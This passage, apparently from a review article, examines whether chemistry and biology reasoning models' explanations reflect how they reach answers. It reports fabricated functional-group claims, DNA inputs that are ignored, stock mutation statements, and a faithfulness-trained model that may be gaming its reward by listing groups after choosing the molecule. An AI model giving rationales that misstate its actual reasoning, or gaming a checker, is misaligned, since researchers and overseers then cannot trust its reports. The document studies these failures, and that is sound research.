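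Wang and colleagues filtered the examples by deleting the answer from each one and having the model regenerate it from the reasoning alone. They kept an example only if the new answer was correct. This removes reasoning that leads to a wrong molecule, but a false claim that doesn't affect the answer can still pass.

### Checking the claims by program

Three of the Chem-R researchers later helped to test the model's claims against molecular structures. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined four open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters. Three were trained for chemistry (Chem-R, ether0 and ChemDFM-R), and the fourth is a small general model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

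Each model answered 16,107 prompts across twelve task variants. In one task, the model reads a caption describing a molecule and writes its SMILES. In another, it describes a given molecule in words. In a third, retrosynthesis, it works out what starting materials would make a given product. The other nine are shorter tasks, such as adding a group to a molecule or building one with a set number of atoms.

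The checker works in four steps:

1. A library of chemical terms and their synonyms picks out the groups that a trace mentions.
2. In the caption task, further rules discard mentions that aren't about the molecule itself, such as a group that belongs only to a substance it was made from.
3. RDKit looks for each remaining group in the relevant structures.
4. A claim counts as a fabrication if none of those structures contains the group and the prompt doesn't mention it either.

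In the caption task, the relevant structures are the correct molecule and the model's answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Chem-R wrote exactly the right molecule, but its trace mentioned nitrogen atoms, which the molecule does not contain.

To score a whole trace, let u be the share of its claimed groups that are fabricated. The fabrication score is

ER = min(100, κu),

where κ is 75 for the caption task and 60 for the others. (ER stands for extrinsic reasoning fabrication. False claims about the general class of a molecule add a similar penalty.)

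Suppose a caption describes a tertiary alcohol with a triazole ring and a chlorinated benzene ring. The trace mentions an alcohol, a triazole, a benzene ring, a chlorine atom and an ester. If the first four are in the correct molecule and the ester appears nowhere, then u = 1/5 and the score is 75 × 0.2 = 15. The score differs from the percentage of false claims, which here is 20%.

All four models fabricated often, the best of them in about 14% of its claims. Average scores across the twelve task variants ranged from 7.6 to 26.4. The three chemistry models did better than the general one.

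Li and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty could warn of fabrication. They measured uncertainty by sampling ten answers to each prompt and seeing how much they varied. Average uncertainty was similar for all the models, although their fabrication scores differed severalfold. This compares only a handful of model averages, so it doesn't show whether a single uncertain answer is more likely to come with a fabrication.

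### Right and wrong answers

The clearest comparison of right and wrong answers is for Chem-R on the caption task, with 3,300 responses. Li and colleagues report that 28% of responses were exactly correct with no fabrication, 13% were exactly correct with at least one fabrication, and 35% of all responses had at least one fabrication. By subtraction, about 22% were not exactly correct and had at least one fabrication, and about 37% were not exactly correct and had none.

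| | No fabrication found | At least one fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct molecule** | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| **Wrong molecule** | 37% | 22% | 59% |
| **Total** | 65% | 35% | 100% |

About 32% of the correct answers came with a fabrication (13/41), compared with about 37% of the wrong ones (22/59). The average fabrication scores were closer, at 6.4 for correct answers and 6.8 for wrong ones, and the correlation between score and correctness was below 0.02 in absolute value.

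Chem-R's molecule was correct 43% of the time (28/65) when the checker found no fabrication in the trace, and 37% of the time (13/35) when it found one. Checking the claimed groups therefore does little to help a chemist judge whether the answer is right.

The results for other tasks were similar. The correlations were −0.04 for describing molecules and −0.05 for retrosynthesis. On the nine shorter tasks, Chem-R was slightly more accurate when its trace contained a fabrication.

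However, the test is more lenient on wrong answers. Suppose the trace that claims an ester is followed by a molecule that does contain one. The answer is now wrong, but the ester claim counts as supported because it matches the model's own answer, so the score falls from 15 to 0. A correct answer can't benefit in this way, because the model's molecule and the correct molecule are the same.

This leniency makes sense if the aim is to find claims that have no basis anywhere, but it may hide a difference between right and wrong answers. Checking every trace against only the caption and the correct molecule would probably show more false claims among the wrong answers, and might make the check better at flagging them. Li and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run that comparison.

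### What the checker can miss

To test whether the checker identifies claims correctly, one team member with chemistry expertise reviewed 257 of them without knowing which model had written them or what the program had decided. The reviewer confirmed that the trace made the claim in 249 cases (96.9%), though this relies on one person's judgement.

Nobody measured how many claims the checker misses. It detects only the terms in its library, so it misses false claims in unusual wording. The traces listed under "No fabrication found" in the table may therefore include many with false statements. If wrong answers tend to come with vaguer or odder wording, the checker would also miss more of their fabrications.

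Even with a perfect list of groups, this checker would test only part of a chemical argument. If a trace names every group correctly but gives the wrong reason for a reaction, the checker will not flag the error. The chemists who rated Chem-R could have caught such a mistake, although they might easily have overlooked a single nonexistent group in a long trace.

### Changing the claims and running the model again

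When a model describes the wrong groups but still writes the right molecule, it may not be using those descriptions. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the functional groups named in a trace with wrong ones, then having the model write its answer again from the altered text. In our example, "alcohol" in the trace might become "amine".

The design avoids two problems with the medical deletion tests. The model always chose its most likely next word, so its answers didn't change at random, and the researchers ran a control in which they replaced group names with synonyms. The table shows Chem-R's results on the caption, description and retrosynthesis tasks, counting only answers that were originally correct.

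| Change | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Group names in the trace replaced by synonyms | 2.3% |
| Group names in the trace replaced by wrong ones | 7% |
| Whole trace replaced by one for another molecule | about 30% |

The 7% figure is three times as high as the control, although Li and colleagues describe the two as close. With nearly 5,000 answers in each row, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, so the named groups seem to have had a small effect on the answers.

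Changing the input had a far larger effect than changing the trace. The researchers had results for 669 correct answers both when they changed chemical groups in the trace and when they changed them in the input. Changing the trace made 34 of these answers wrong (5.1%), while changing the input made 276 wrong (41.3%). The share made wrong by changing the input ranged from 16% to 78% across the three models and two sets of tasks in this comparison.

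"Spoiled" is a slightly unfair word for the second result. If a caption now names an amine instead of an alcohol, the original molecule no longer fits, so the model should change its answer. The 41.3% is therefore evidence that Chem-R uses the information in the prompt. The 58.7% of answers that stayed the same are more surprising. Some captions give the same information twice, for example by calling a molecule both a "tertiary alcohol" and a "cyclopentanol", so the model could still infer the original group. It may also have reproduced some molecules from its training data.

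Redundancy makes single deletions hard to interpret in medicine, and it could also explain why changing the trace had so little effect here. If the trace only repeats the caption, the model can still use the original caption after the copy is altered. Li and colleagues checked for this by separating claims that repeat the input from claims the model had inferred. Changing either kind barely moved the probability of the correct answer. But a trace can also repeat a claim in another form, such as a piece of SMILES, which would remain after the claim was changed.

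Chem-R still gave the right answer about 93% of the time when a true group in its reasoning was replaced with a wrong one. This largely explains how the model can make false claims and still produce correct molecules. Li and colleagues don't report the reverse test, in which they would correct a false claim the model had written itself and check whether a wrong answer became right.

### The pieces of structure in the trace

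Replacing the whole trace spoiled about 30% of answers, even though the named groups seem to matter little. The fragments of SMILES that Chem-R often writes in its trace may explain this. Li and colleagues suspected that the model uses them as rough drafts of the answer.

They took correct answers whose traces contained a draft and replaced the draft with a valid SMILES string for a different structure, leaving the sentences unchanged. This made 11.4% of the answers wrong. Changing the group names in the same traces made 5.7% wrong.

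Copying a finished answer from the trace explains only part of this effect. In about 14% of its traces, Chem-R writes the full answer and then copies it out. Most drafts contain only part of the molecule, and changing those drafts still spoiled 11.5% of the answers.

Blanking out a draft did less damage than replacing it, so part of the 11.4% comes from the wrong structure misleading the model rather than from losing something it needed. Blanking is therefore the better measure of how much the model relied on its own draft. Tests that edit a medical image description have the same difficulty separating the two effects.

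ChemDFM-R writes SMILES in only 8% of its traces with correct answers, and Li and colleagues use it as a negative control. Yet replacing its SMILES drafts spoiled 7.3% of the answers, not far below Chem-R's figure. Drafts may matter for this model too when it writes them.

The researchers also calculated how sensitive the answer's probability was to each piece of text in the trace. For Chem-R, SMILES fragments had about 2.5 times the average influence, while words for functional groups had less than average. Ether0 showed a similar pattern. For ChemDFM-R, influence seemed to be spread over descriptions of the molecule's framework, positions and names, but the categories were too coarse to be sure. These measurements show where to look for an effect but don't establish one by themselves.

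The experiments suggest that some of the text in Chem-R's trace helps produce the answer, so the trace is more than a rationalization. But the sentences about functional groups, which a chemist would naturally read as the reasons, are often false and rarely affect the answer. The drafts have more influence, though a fragment such as CC(=O)O shows what the model was building without giving a reason for it.

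It is less certain how much Chem-R needs its trace. Before Wang and colleagues taught it to reason, they trained it on plain questions and answers. At that stage it got 43% of molecules right on the caption task, compared with 42% for the finished model. Reaction prediction also barely changed, from 83% to 82%, although the later training greatly improved yield prediction and reagent selection. So the trace may add little on the caption task. A trace about another molecule could still mislead a model that would have managed without one, and that would account for some of the 30%.

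### What models misread in a structure

Some false claims may be reading errors. In the caption task the model isn't given a structure, but in retrosynthesis it starts from a SMILES string, which it can misread. In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) tested this reading skill on its own in 38 open-weight models, including ether0 and ChemDFM-R, using 5,111 questions that a program can mark exactly.

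Some questions ask how many times a feature appears in a molecule, and paired questions ask which atoms are involved. A third type asks for a new molecule that meets given conditions. The paired questions are useful because a model can get a count right by luck or habit. If it also identifies the right atoms, it has probably found the feature.

| Model | Counting | Pointing to the atoms | Building a molecule |
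|---|---|---|---|
| ether0 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 17.5% |
| ChemDFM-R | 12.9% | 2.8% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 36.4% | 30.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning | 46.8% | 42.5% | 53.7% |

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, did best overall, and its score fell only slightly when it had to point to the atoms. ChemDFM-R's score fell steeply, so most of its correct counts may not have come from finding the feature. Formatting errors could explain part of the drop, since the chemistry models were also worse at giving answers in the requested format. Bartmann and colleagues found that most chemistry models did worse than the general models they were built from.

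Rewriting a molecule as a different but equivalent SMILES string lowered the scores of all ten leading models. A model that based its answers on the structure would give the same answer for CCO and OCC. The drop suggests that these models rely partly on familiar strings.

A language-model judge graded 300 traces on questions that no model had solved, to find where the reasoning failed. The models mostly read the string and its rings adequately, but they failed at recognising functional groups and at stereochemistry (how atoms are arranged in space). Some judged whether a ring was aromatic only by the lower-case letters in SMILES. Others read a molecule's handedness directly from the @ and @@ symbols instead of applying the chemical rules for ranking the atoms around the centre. Because these were the hardest questions, the 300 traces don't show how common such mistakes are in general. The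 judge may also have made the same mistakes.

The functional groups a model names are therefore among the least reliable parts of its description of a molecule, but a chemist can check them with RDKit more easily than most other parts.

### Withholding the reward from false reasoning

Since a program can detect fabrications, researchers can also train models to avoid them. Ordinary training on answers doesn't teach this. Li and colleagues followed Chem-R through its development and found that its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, fabricated 34.7% of its claims. Training on chemistry with example traces lowered the rate to 22.1%. Rewarding correct answers then barely changed the rate, at 22.6%, as one would expect, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether its trace is true or false.

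They continued training Chem-R with a different reward and named the result Chem-R-Faithful. The reward is

r = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer + 0.4 × (1 − error score/100) + 0.2 × grounding,

but the answer term counts only if the trace has no fabrications. The error score combines fabrications with other mistakes in the trace and answer. The grounding term increases with the number of real groups named, up to five, and shrinks when some of the named groups are false:

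grounding = 2 × (min(true groups, 5) / 5) × (true groups / all groups named).

If the trace with four real groups and a false ester has a correct answer and no other mistakes, its fabrication score of 15 is weighted by a quarter, giving an error score of 3.75. Grounding is 2 × 4/5 × 4/5 = 1.28. The answer term is 0, so the total reward is 0.1 + 0 + 0.385 + 0.256, or about 0.74. If the model leaves out the ester, the answer term counts in full and the total rises to 1.22.

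Training with this reward lowered the share of fabricated claims to 4.3%, and Li and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy. But the other measurements also changed. The last two rows count only correct answers whose traces contain a SMILES draft.

| | Chem-R | Chem-R-Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Claims fabricated | 22.6% | 4.3% |
| Traces containing the full answer | 14% | 22% |
| Answers spoiled by wrong group names | 5.7% | 1.8% |
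| Answers spoiled by a wrong SMILES draft | 11.4% | 31.9% |

Li and colleagues warn that the model may be taking a shortcut to the reward by choosing a molecule early, writing it down, and then listing the groups it contains. A claimed group counts as supported if the model's own answer contains it, so the list will be accurate even if it played no part in choosing the molecule.

The third row fits that suspicion. After training, the named groups were correct much more often, but changing them affected even fewer answers. By this measure, retraining made Chem-R's stated reasons more grounded but not more faithful. The answers did depend more on the drafts, so the trace as a whole may have become more important.

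The same rules supplied both the reward and the score, as in FaithMed's training on a medical rubric. Chem-R-Faithful might therefore have learned to make false claims in words that the checker doesn't recognise, and nobody can rule this out without measuring how many claims the checker misses. Li and colleagues trained only one such model, once, and present it as a proof of concept.

The penalty for false claims still matters a great deal, as an earlier reward without one shows. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Large Language Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model called MPPReasoner to predict properties such as whether a compound damages DNA. One part of its reward also used RDKit:

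structure reward = (real features that the trace mentions) / (all real features).

The formula rewards a trace for listing every kind of feature a molecule has but doesn't penalize it for listing features the molecule lacks. If a molecule has four kinds of features, a trace that lists all four gets the full reward, even if it also lists six imaginary ones.

Adding this reward, together with one for applying chemical principles correctly, improved the predictions. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, rose from 0.788 to 0.819 on the kinds of data used in training and from 0.777 to 0.798 on other kinds. GPT-4o also rated the model's reasoning above that of its competitors. Zhuang and colleagues didn't count invented features, so the higher ratings don't show that the model stopped making them up.

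MPPReasoner could also be getting its answers from the prompt, which includes the five most similar molecules from the training data as solved examples. If most of them are toxic, the model could copy that label and then cite a nitro group in its rationale. A chemist could test for this by keeping the five examples fixed and replacing the new molecule's nitro group with something harmless.

### Building the answer out of checked steps

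When a checker only reads finished traces, the model can still give an answer that doesn't follow from its trace. Li and Bian (2026), in *MolLean*, try to prevent this by having the model build its answer through steps in a formal language. Each step can add an atom, attach a group or claim that the molecule has, say, three carbons. A program tracks the current molecule and accepts or rejects each step. The final answer is the molecule produced by the accepted steps.

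Suppose a trace starts with ethanol and attaches a carbon to make propanol. If the trace then lists the molecule as having four carbons, the program rejects the claim because propanol has three. The model can revise its trace up to eight times after a rejection.

With this method, Qwen3.6-27B got 33.1% of molecules right on the same caption task, compared with 18.1% when it reasoned in ordinary text. Some of that gain comes from more attempts, but the model reached 25.3% without any revisions. The table sorts its 3,300 final results.

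| | Correct molecule | Wrong molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepted the whole trace | 1,075 | 1,533 |
| Program did not accept it | 17 | 675 |

The answer was correct 41% of the time when the program accepted the trace, but only 2.5% of the time when it didn't. A failed check is therefore a strong warning that the answer is wrong. A fabrication in Chem-R's traces is a much weaker one, since the corresponding figures were 43% and 37%. This is probably because a rejected step in this system affects the molecule being built, while a false sentence in an ordinary trace usually affects nothing. Rejected traces also include ones that the program couldn't read.

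But 59% of the accepted traces still led to the wrong molecule. The program checks whether each step is valid, and valid steps can solve the wrong problem. Li and Bian give the example of a trace that lowers a molecule's drug-likeness score when the task was to raise it. Every step can pass if the trace states the wrong goal. With captions, the model has to turn a description into the right structural requirements, and the program can't check whether any are missing.

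The method ties the answer to the written steps, which none of the other systems here can guarantee. But one permitted step introduces an entire candidate molecule at once, so a model that uses this step can pass the structural checks without recording why it chose that molecule.

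## DNA, proteins and cells: does the model read its biological data?

Chem-R could read its molecules as text, but biological data is harder to give to a language model, because a DNA sequence can be thousands of letters long and a cell can have thousands of active genes. Many researchers therefore connect two models. A *foundation model* trained on DNA, proteins or cells turns the data into lists of numbers, and a language model receives those numbers together with ordinary text, such as the name of a gene.

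A language model that has learned which disease goes with a gene can name the disease from the text without using the DNA, and its rationale may still describe a mutation. Similarly, GPT-5 could answer questions about medical images it never received.

### The case for BioReason

Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *BioReason*, presented a model that predicts which disease a genetic variant contributes to. It works in four steps:

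1. Evo2, a foundation model for DNA, processes a reference sequence and the variant. Most variants differ from the reference by only one to three letters in about 4,000.
2. A small trained layer converts Evo2's output into a form that the language model, Qwen3, can take as input.
3. Qwen3 receives this input along with a question that names the gene, its chromosome and its molecular pathway.
4. Qwen3 writes a reasoning trace and then names a disease.

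The questions cover 1,449 variants and 37 diseases from KEGG, a curated database of molecular pathways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the example traces for training, using disease information from the same database.

In the paper's case study, BioReason correctly linked a variant of the gene PFN1 to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Its ten-step rationale began with a change of one DNA letter from C to G, followed by a damaged protein, a weakened cell skeleton, blocked transport along nerve fibres and the death of the nerve cells. Fallahpour and colleagues argue that researchers can examine the model's logic in such rationales and turn it into hypotheses to test. In the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues express the same hope for reasoning models in general, but they also cite a medical model that was 95% accurate even though its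 logic was clinically incorrect 68% of the time.

The accuracy figures also seem to support the design. The table shows the versions built from Evo2 and the larger of two Qwen3 models. When tested alone, the language model received the DNA as plain letters.

| Model | Which disease? | Harmful or harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Evo2 alone | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Language model alone | 93.5% | 49.0% |
| Both (BioReason) | 97.2% | 80.2% |

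On the disease task, BioReason answers about 11 more of the 290 test questions correctly than the language model alone. Its lead is much larger on the second task, where the text gives only the gene and chromosome. So this design can use DNA when the text doesn't reveal the answer. But the mechanistic traces come from the disease task, where the text reveals a lot about the answer.

In the PFN1 case, the question already named the gene and its role in the cell skeleton. A language model could write nearly all of the rationale from general knowledge, and only the change from C to G had to come from the DNA. The last stage of training gave 2 points for the correct disease and up to 1.75 for brevity and formatting, but none for an accurate reasoning trace, so it didn't encourage the model to get this detail right.

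### Scrambling the DNA

Fang, Fesser and colleagues tested BioReason and five other models in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026). The BioReason team hadn't released its trained models, so Fang and Fesser's team used versions from *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), which has four of the same authors.

In the first test, they scrambled the letters of both DNA sequences, ran Evo2 on the result and left the text unchanged. Scrambling preserves the length and letter counts but destroys the gene and the mutation. If BioReason relies on the DNA to find the right disease, its accuracy should fall.

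BioReason's accuracy was 0.847 with both intact and scrambled DNA, but 101 of its 1,449 answers (7.0%) changed: 35 from right to wrong, 36 from wrong to right, and 30 from one wrong disease to another. Chance can't explain these changes, because running the same question twice always gave the same answer. The DNA therefore influences BioReason's answers, but is as likely to make them wrong as right. Measuring only how often answers changed would have missed this, because all 101 changes would have counted as evidence use.

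The DNA can add little because the gene's name is usually enough to identify the disease. Fang and colleagues built a lookup table that matches each gene with its most common disease in the training data, and it was right on 93.2% of test questions. For 1,284 of the 1,449 questions (89%), the dataset pairs the question's wording with only one disease.

Most of these questions came from the training data, so BioReason could have memorised the answers. But a larger version that Fang and colleagues trained gave the same result on 145 held-out questions. It scored 90.1%, and scrambling the DNA lowered that by only 0.2 percentage points.

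BioReason-Pro, a later model for proteins, behaved similarly. It predicts a protein's functions as terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary. Its input combines numbers from ESM3, a protein foundation model, with two kinds of text: descriptions of the protein's family from the InterPro database, and a draft list of GO terms from another model, GO-GPT.

Scrambling the sequence given to ESM3 changed BioReason-Pro's Fmax, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.855 to 0.856 across 14,102 human proteins. The list of predicted terms changed for 46.8% of the proteins, but the predictions improved about as often (11.2% of proteins) as they got worse (10.8%).

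### When the DNA and the text disagree

Scrambled DNA doesn't occur in nature, so Evo2's output for it may be unlike anything the language model saw in training. Fang and colleagues therefore used real data, pairing the DNA of one variant with text giving the gene name and pathway of another. They included only questions that BioReason had answered correctly when the DNA and text matched. BioReason gave the disease that matched the text in 97.9% of the 1,216 mismatched cases.

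This test is a little unfair to BioReason because the question names a gene and asks which disease this version of it contributes to. If the question names FUS but the DNA comes from elsewhere, a FUS disease is still a reasonable answer. A careful geneticist would point out the mismatch, but the researchers didn't count that response. The scrambling test is better evidence that the DNA doesn't help BioReason, since the conflict test shows which source it follows when the two disagree.

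When GO-GPT's list conflicted with the other two sources, BioReason-Pro followed the list 99.7% of the time. GO-GPT makes that list from the protein's sequence, so BioReason-Pro does use the sequence, but mostly through GO-GPT's interpretation of it. Any mistake GO-GPT makes is therefore likely to reappear in the final prediction.

As in the medical ablation tests, the inputs might be redundant, with BioReason using the DNA only when the text isn't enough. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the pathway, the gene's name or both from the text, and scrambled the DNA in each case. Accuracy fell without the gene's name, but scrambling still made little difference.

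That makes redundancy an unlikely explanation for the result. However, BioReason's training questions always included the full text, so training never required the model to answer without it.

### Was the answer in the numbers?

Perhaps the DNA didn't help because Evo2's numbers contain nothing useful about the disease. A *linear probe* can test this. It is a simple classifier that learns one set of weights for each possible answer. For a list of numbers z and a disease d, it calculates

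score(d) = w(d) · z + b(d),

where w(d) holds the weights for that disease and b(d) is a constant. It then picks the disease with the highest score. Researchers train the probe on some cases and test it on others. If it does better than a guess based on the text, the numbers contain information that the text lacks.

Fang and colleagues used the 165 questions where the same wording goes with more than one disease. On these questions, the probe scored 0.735 using the numbers that Qwen3 receives, while always choosing the most common disease for the wording scored 0.708. Versions of BioReason trained only on example traces, with different training settings, scored lower than both, between about 0.42 and 0.58.

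But the probe's advantage is only four or five questions, and it depends on one gene. PRNP, whose variants cause several prion diseases, accounts for 98 of the 165 questions, and the probe scored 0.855 on those. By subtraction, it scored only about 0.56 on the other 67, well below the text-based guess's overall score of 0.708. This is decent evidence that Evo2's numbers help to distinguish the PRNP diseases, but not that they do so for the other five genes in the test.

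For BioReason-Pro, the researchers compared proteins from the same family that differ in one function. The table gives the AUC for each function; guessing would score 0.5.

| Function | Probe on the numbers the language model receives | BioReason-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Transport to a particular part of the cell | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| Binding to DNA | 0.898 | 0.736 |

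The probe was clearly better only at recognising proteins that bind to DNA. Its task was also easier, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each function, while BioReason-Pro has to predict every function at once. A probe can show that information is present, but the language model may still need different training to extract it.

### The same mutation in every trace

BioReason's traces start with a description of the mutation, which a program can compare with the DNA. On the 145 held-out questions, the version trained with rewards always wrote that T had changed to C, even when the DNA was scrambled.

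In 111 of these questions, the real mutation changed a single letter, and T to C was correct for 8 of them (7.2%). The other 34 involved deletions, insertions or longer changes, so the statement was false for all 34. An earlier version, trained only on example traces, varied its claims more but was right even less often (3.6%).

T to C is the most common change in the training data, so the model probably learned it as a stock opening. Because this statement never varies, it can't help a geneticist tell a right prediction from a wrong one. The traces also give the mutation's exact position on the chromosome, which isn't in the input. The model probably learned to include this from its example traces too.

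The later steps of a trace can still be biologically sound. For example, damage to the cell skeleton is a sensible link between PFN1 and ALS, whichever DNA letter changed. But BioReason presents these steps as consequences of a mutation that it has usually misidentified.

BioReason-Pro has a different problem, because its final predictions can omit functions that its traces cite evidence for. Fang and colleagues looked at 53 conflicts in which only the InterPro text implied a particular function, such as DNA binding. Every trace cited the relevant InterPro entry, and 23 also described the function in the model's own words, but none of the 53 final predictions included the function. In one example, the trace describes a part of the protein that recognises DNA, but the prediction has no term for DNA binding.

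Leaving the function out may be sensible when GO-GPT's list doesn't include it, but a biologist who reads only the trace would get the wrong prediction.

### Cell types and ribosomal genes

Cell2Sentence-Scale (C2S-Scale) predicts a cell's type from a list of up to 1,000 gene names, ordered from most to least active, so it doesn't need a separate foundation model for its data. Fang and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter version to name the type of each of 2,000 cells and then list the genes that supported its answer.

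Of the genes cited in the rationales, 94% to 99% were in the cell's list. But depending on the dataset, 63% to 85% of the cited genes were ribosomal. These genes help build the machinery that makes proteins, which nearly every cell needs, so they reveal little about a cell's type. Only 10.6% of the cited genes were *marker genes*, which are more active in one cell type than in others, compared with 16.2% if the same number of genes had been picked from the list at random.

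Yet the predictions depended heavily on marker genes. In a separate test on 4,846 cells, deleting all the markers of a cell's true type lowered accuracy from 0.446 to 0.127. When the researchers deleted the same number of other genes with similar activity, accuracy stayed at 0.446. C2S-Scale relied on marker genes for its predictions but mostly cited ribosomal genes as its reasons. Nobody deleted the ribosomal genes on their own, so they may also have had some influence.

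The model may simply be bad at writing rationales. When Fang and colleagues asked for at most ten genes and no ribosomal ones, it still listed about 62, of which 70% were ribosomal. The smaller 2-billion-parameter version didn't write rationales. Asking for a rationale also changed the predicted type for 18.2% of cells and lowered accuracy from 0.45 to 0.41.

The first few genes in each rationale were more relevant. The table shows how many of the first five were markers, with the figure for random picks in brackets. It includes only predictions that named a cell type from the same dataset, which excludes 800 of the 1,252 wrong predictions.

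| | Markers of the predicted type | Markers of the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (748) | 35.4% (20.6%) | 35.2% (19.9%) |
| Wrong predictions (452) | 24.2% (9.9%) | 13.7% (9.4%) |

When the prediction was wrong, the first genes cited were more often markers of the predicted cell type than of the true one. These genes may have caused the error. But the prompt has the model name the cell type first, so the model could also have chosen genes to fit that answer. Deleting the first five genes and running the model again would help distinguish these explanations.

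The pattern also depends on the prompt. When the researchers gave the model a list of cell types to choose from, the figures for wrong predictions were 14.9% for the predicted type and 13.7% for the true type.

A biologist using the model doesn't know the true cell type, but can count how many of the first five genes are known markers of the predicted type. With the original prompt, about 1.8 of the five would be markers on average when the prediction is correct, and 1.2 when it is wrong. That difference is too small for the biologist to tell whether a single prediction is correct.

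### Models that do use their data

The results for BioReason don't apply to all models of this kind. The scores in the table use different scales, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Model and task | Score with intact data | Score with scrambled data | Source followed in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason, disease | 0.847 | 0.847 | Text (97.9%) |
| BioReason-Pro, protein function | 0.855 | 0.856 | GO-GPT's text (99.7%) |
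| ChatNT, splice donor sites in DNA | 0.988 | 0.502 | Not tested |
| Prot2Text-V2, protein description | – | 0.177 lower | Protein sequence (97.0%) |
| CellWhisperer, cell type (one dataset) | 0.98 | 0.53 | Cell data (96.1%) |
| C2S-Scale, cell type | 0.446 | 0.351 | Cell data (93.7%) |

ChatNT answers yes-or-no questions about DNA, such as whether a sequence contains a splice site, where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The questions don't describe the particular sequence, so ChatNT has to use the DNA to do better than chance. Scrambling the DNA usually destroys a splice site, so "no" may well become the right answer. The drop to 0.502 after scrambling therefore shows that ChatNT responds to the DNA, not that it performs poorly.

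For Prot2Text-V2, which describes what a protein does, the drop of 0.177 comes from a test without the protein's name and species. The cases where the name and sequence conflicted are more informative, because the model could have relied on the name instead. In 97.0% of these 1,264 cases, the description was closer to the function of the protein whose sequence the model had received.

Fang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference. BioReason and BioReason-Pro always had text that nearly gave away the answer. For Prot2Text-V2, the protein's name was hidden 80% of the time during training, so the model often had to work from the sequence. ChatNT, CellWhisperer and C2S-Scale had no such text.

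This explanation fits BioReason's results, where the DNA helped much more on the task with less text. But the six models differ in many other ways, and Fang and colleagues present the pattern only as an observation. Retraining BioReason with the gene's name hidden in most questions would test the explanation directly.

More accurate models didn't always use the data more. Training with rewards raised BioReason's accuracy from 0.823 to 0.847, but the share of answers that changed when the DNA was scrambled fell from 15.8% to 7.0%. Across 42 versions of BioReason, higher accuracy didn't consistently come with a greater benefit from the DNA. The larger version of C2S-Scale, however, was more accurate and depended more on marker genes.

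### Teaching BioReason to name the mutation

BioReason may misstate the mutation because nothing in its training rewards getting it right. If so, one remedy is to train it to state the mutation correctly. Fang and colleagues tried this by replacing the long example traces with a single line giving the original and changed letters. They also placed the mutation at the same position in every sequence.

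At first this seemed to work. With sequences of 257 letters, the model named the right change on 67.1% of the held-out questions, compared with 8.0% for a model trained on the long traces. Scrambling the DNA lowered its score to 12.2%, so the model was using the DNA.

But 135 of the 145 held-out questions used DNA that had also appeared in training, paired with different text. The researchers then sorted the held-out and validation questions by whether the DNA was new to the model.

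| | DNA seen in training (218 questions) | New DNA (72 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to name the mutation | 69.1% | 14.8% |
| Always answering "T to C" | 10.1% | 11.1% |

On new DNA, the model did barely better than always predicting the most common mutation. It had mostly learned to recognise familiar sequences and recall their mutations. So even when a test scrambles the input, memorisation can look like reading unless some of the test sequences are new.

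Scrambling the DNA left the model unable to name the mutation but lowered its disease accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. A reasoning trace can therefore change with the evidence while the answer still depends mainly on the gene's name.

Disease accuracy averaged 97.0% with the single-line traces and 90.1% with the long mechanistic explanations, over three training runs each. Training also weighted words differently in the two versions, so trace length may not be the cause of the gap. Still, the result doesn't suggest that BioReason needs its long explanations to find the right disease.

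### Replacing the gene names

Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *GenoMorph*, tried to remove the shortcut from the text by replacing every gene and molecule name in BioReason's questions with a symbol such as "gene_1". They left the DNA and the structure of the pathways unchanged. They also built a model, GenoMorph, which lets the DNA input vary with the question and can return to that input during its reasoning.

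| Model | Accuracy with real names | Accuracy with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with text only | 89.0% | 49.3% |
| BioReason, trained on example traces | 90.7% | 60.3% |
| GenoMorph | 95.5% | 92.1% |
| GenoMorph, final version | 97.6% | 94.8% |

Halder and colleagues conclude that GenoMorph relies mainly on the DNA rather than on memorised links between genes and diseases, but their test shows only that it doesn't need the real gene names. Each gene had the same symbol in training and testing, so a model could learn that "gene_1" goes with breast cancer just as it could learn this about BRCA1. The lookup table that Fang and colleagues built would score the same with symbols as with names, and its 93.2% is close to GenoMorph's results.

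The text-only model's drop to 49.3% shows that it didn't learn the new links well, but GenoMorph had different training and may have learned them better. An early version of GenoMorph already had the new connection to the DNA but scored only 55.9% with symbols. Accuracy rose to 90.3% after a further training stage that taught the model to replace its most confident reasoning steps with placeholders. That stage added no new information about the DNA, so the increase may have come from better learning in general.

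GenoMorph's errors also raise doubts about whether it reads the DNA. Halder and colleagues examined 13 wrong answers, and in 7 of them the model had answered "prion disease" instead of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. They treat this as a difference in naming rather than a reasoning failure. But inherited Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease comes from variants of PRNP, the gene involved in most of the questions that a model can't answer from the text alone. GenoMorph may have gotten these questions wrong because it didn't use the DNA sequence.

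The obvious next test is to scramble the DNA, which Halder and colleagues don't report doing. If GenoMorph relies on the DNA, its accuracy with symbols should fall sharply. Researchers could also assign new random symbols for every question, so that no link between a symbol and a disease carries over from training. A model that reads the DNA should still do well, provided the test includes sequences it hasn't seen.

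## Physics: does the derivation lead to the stated answer?

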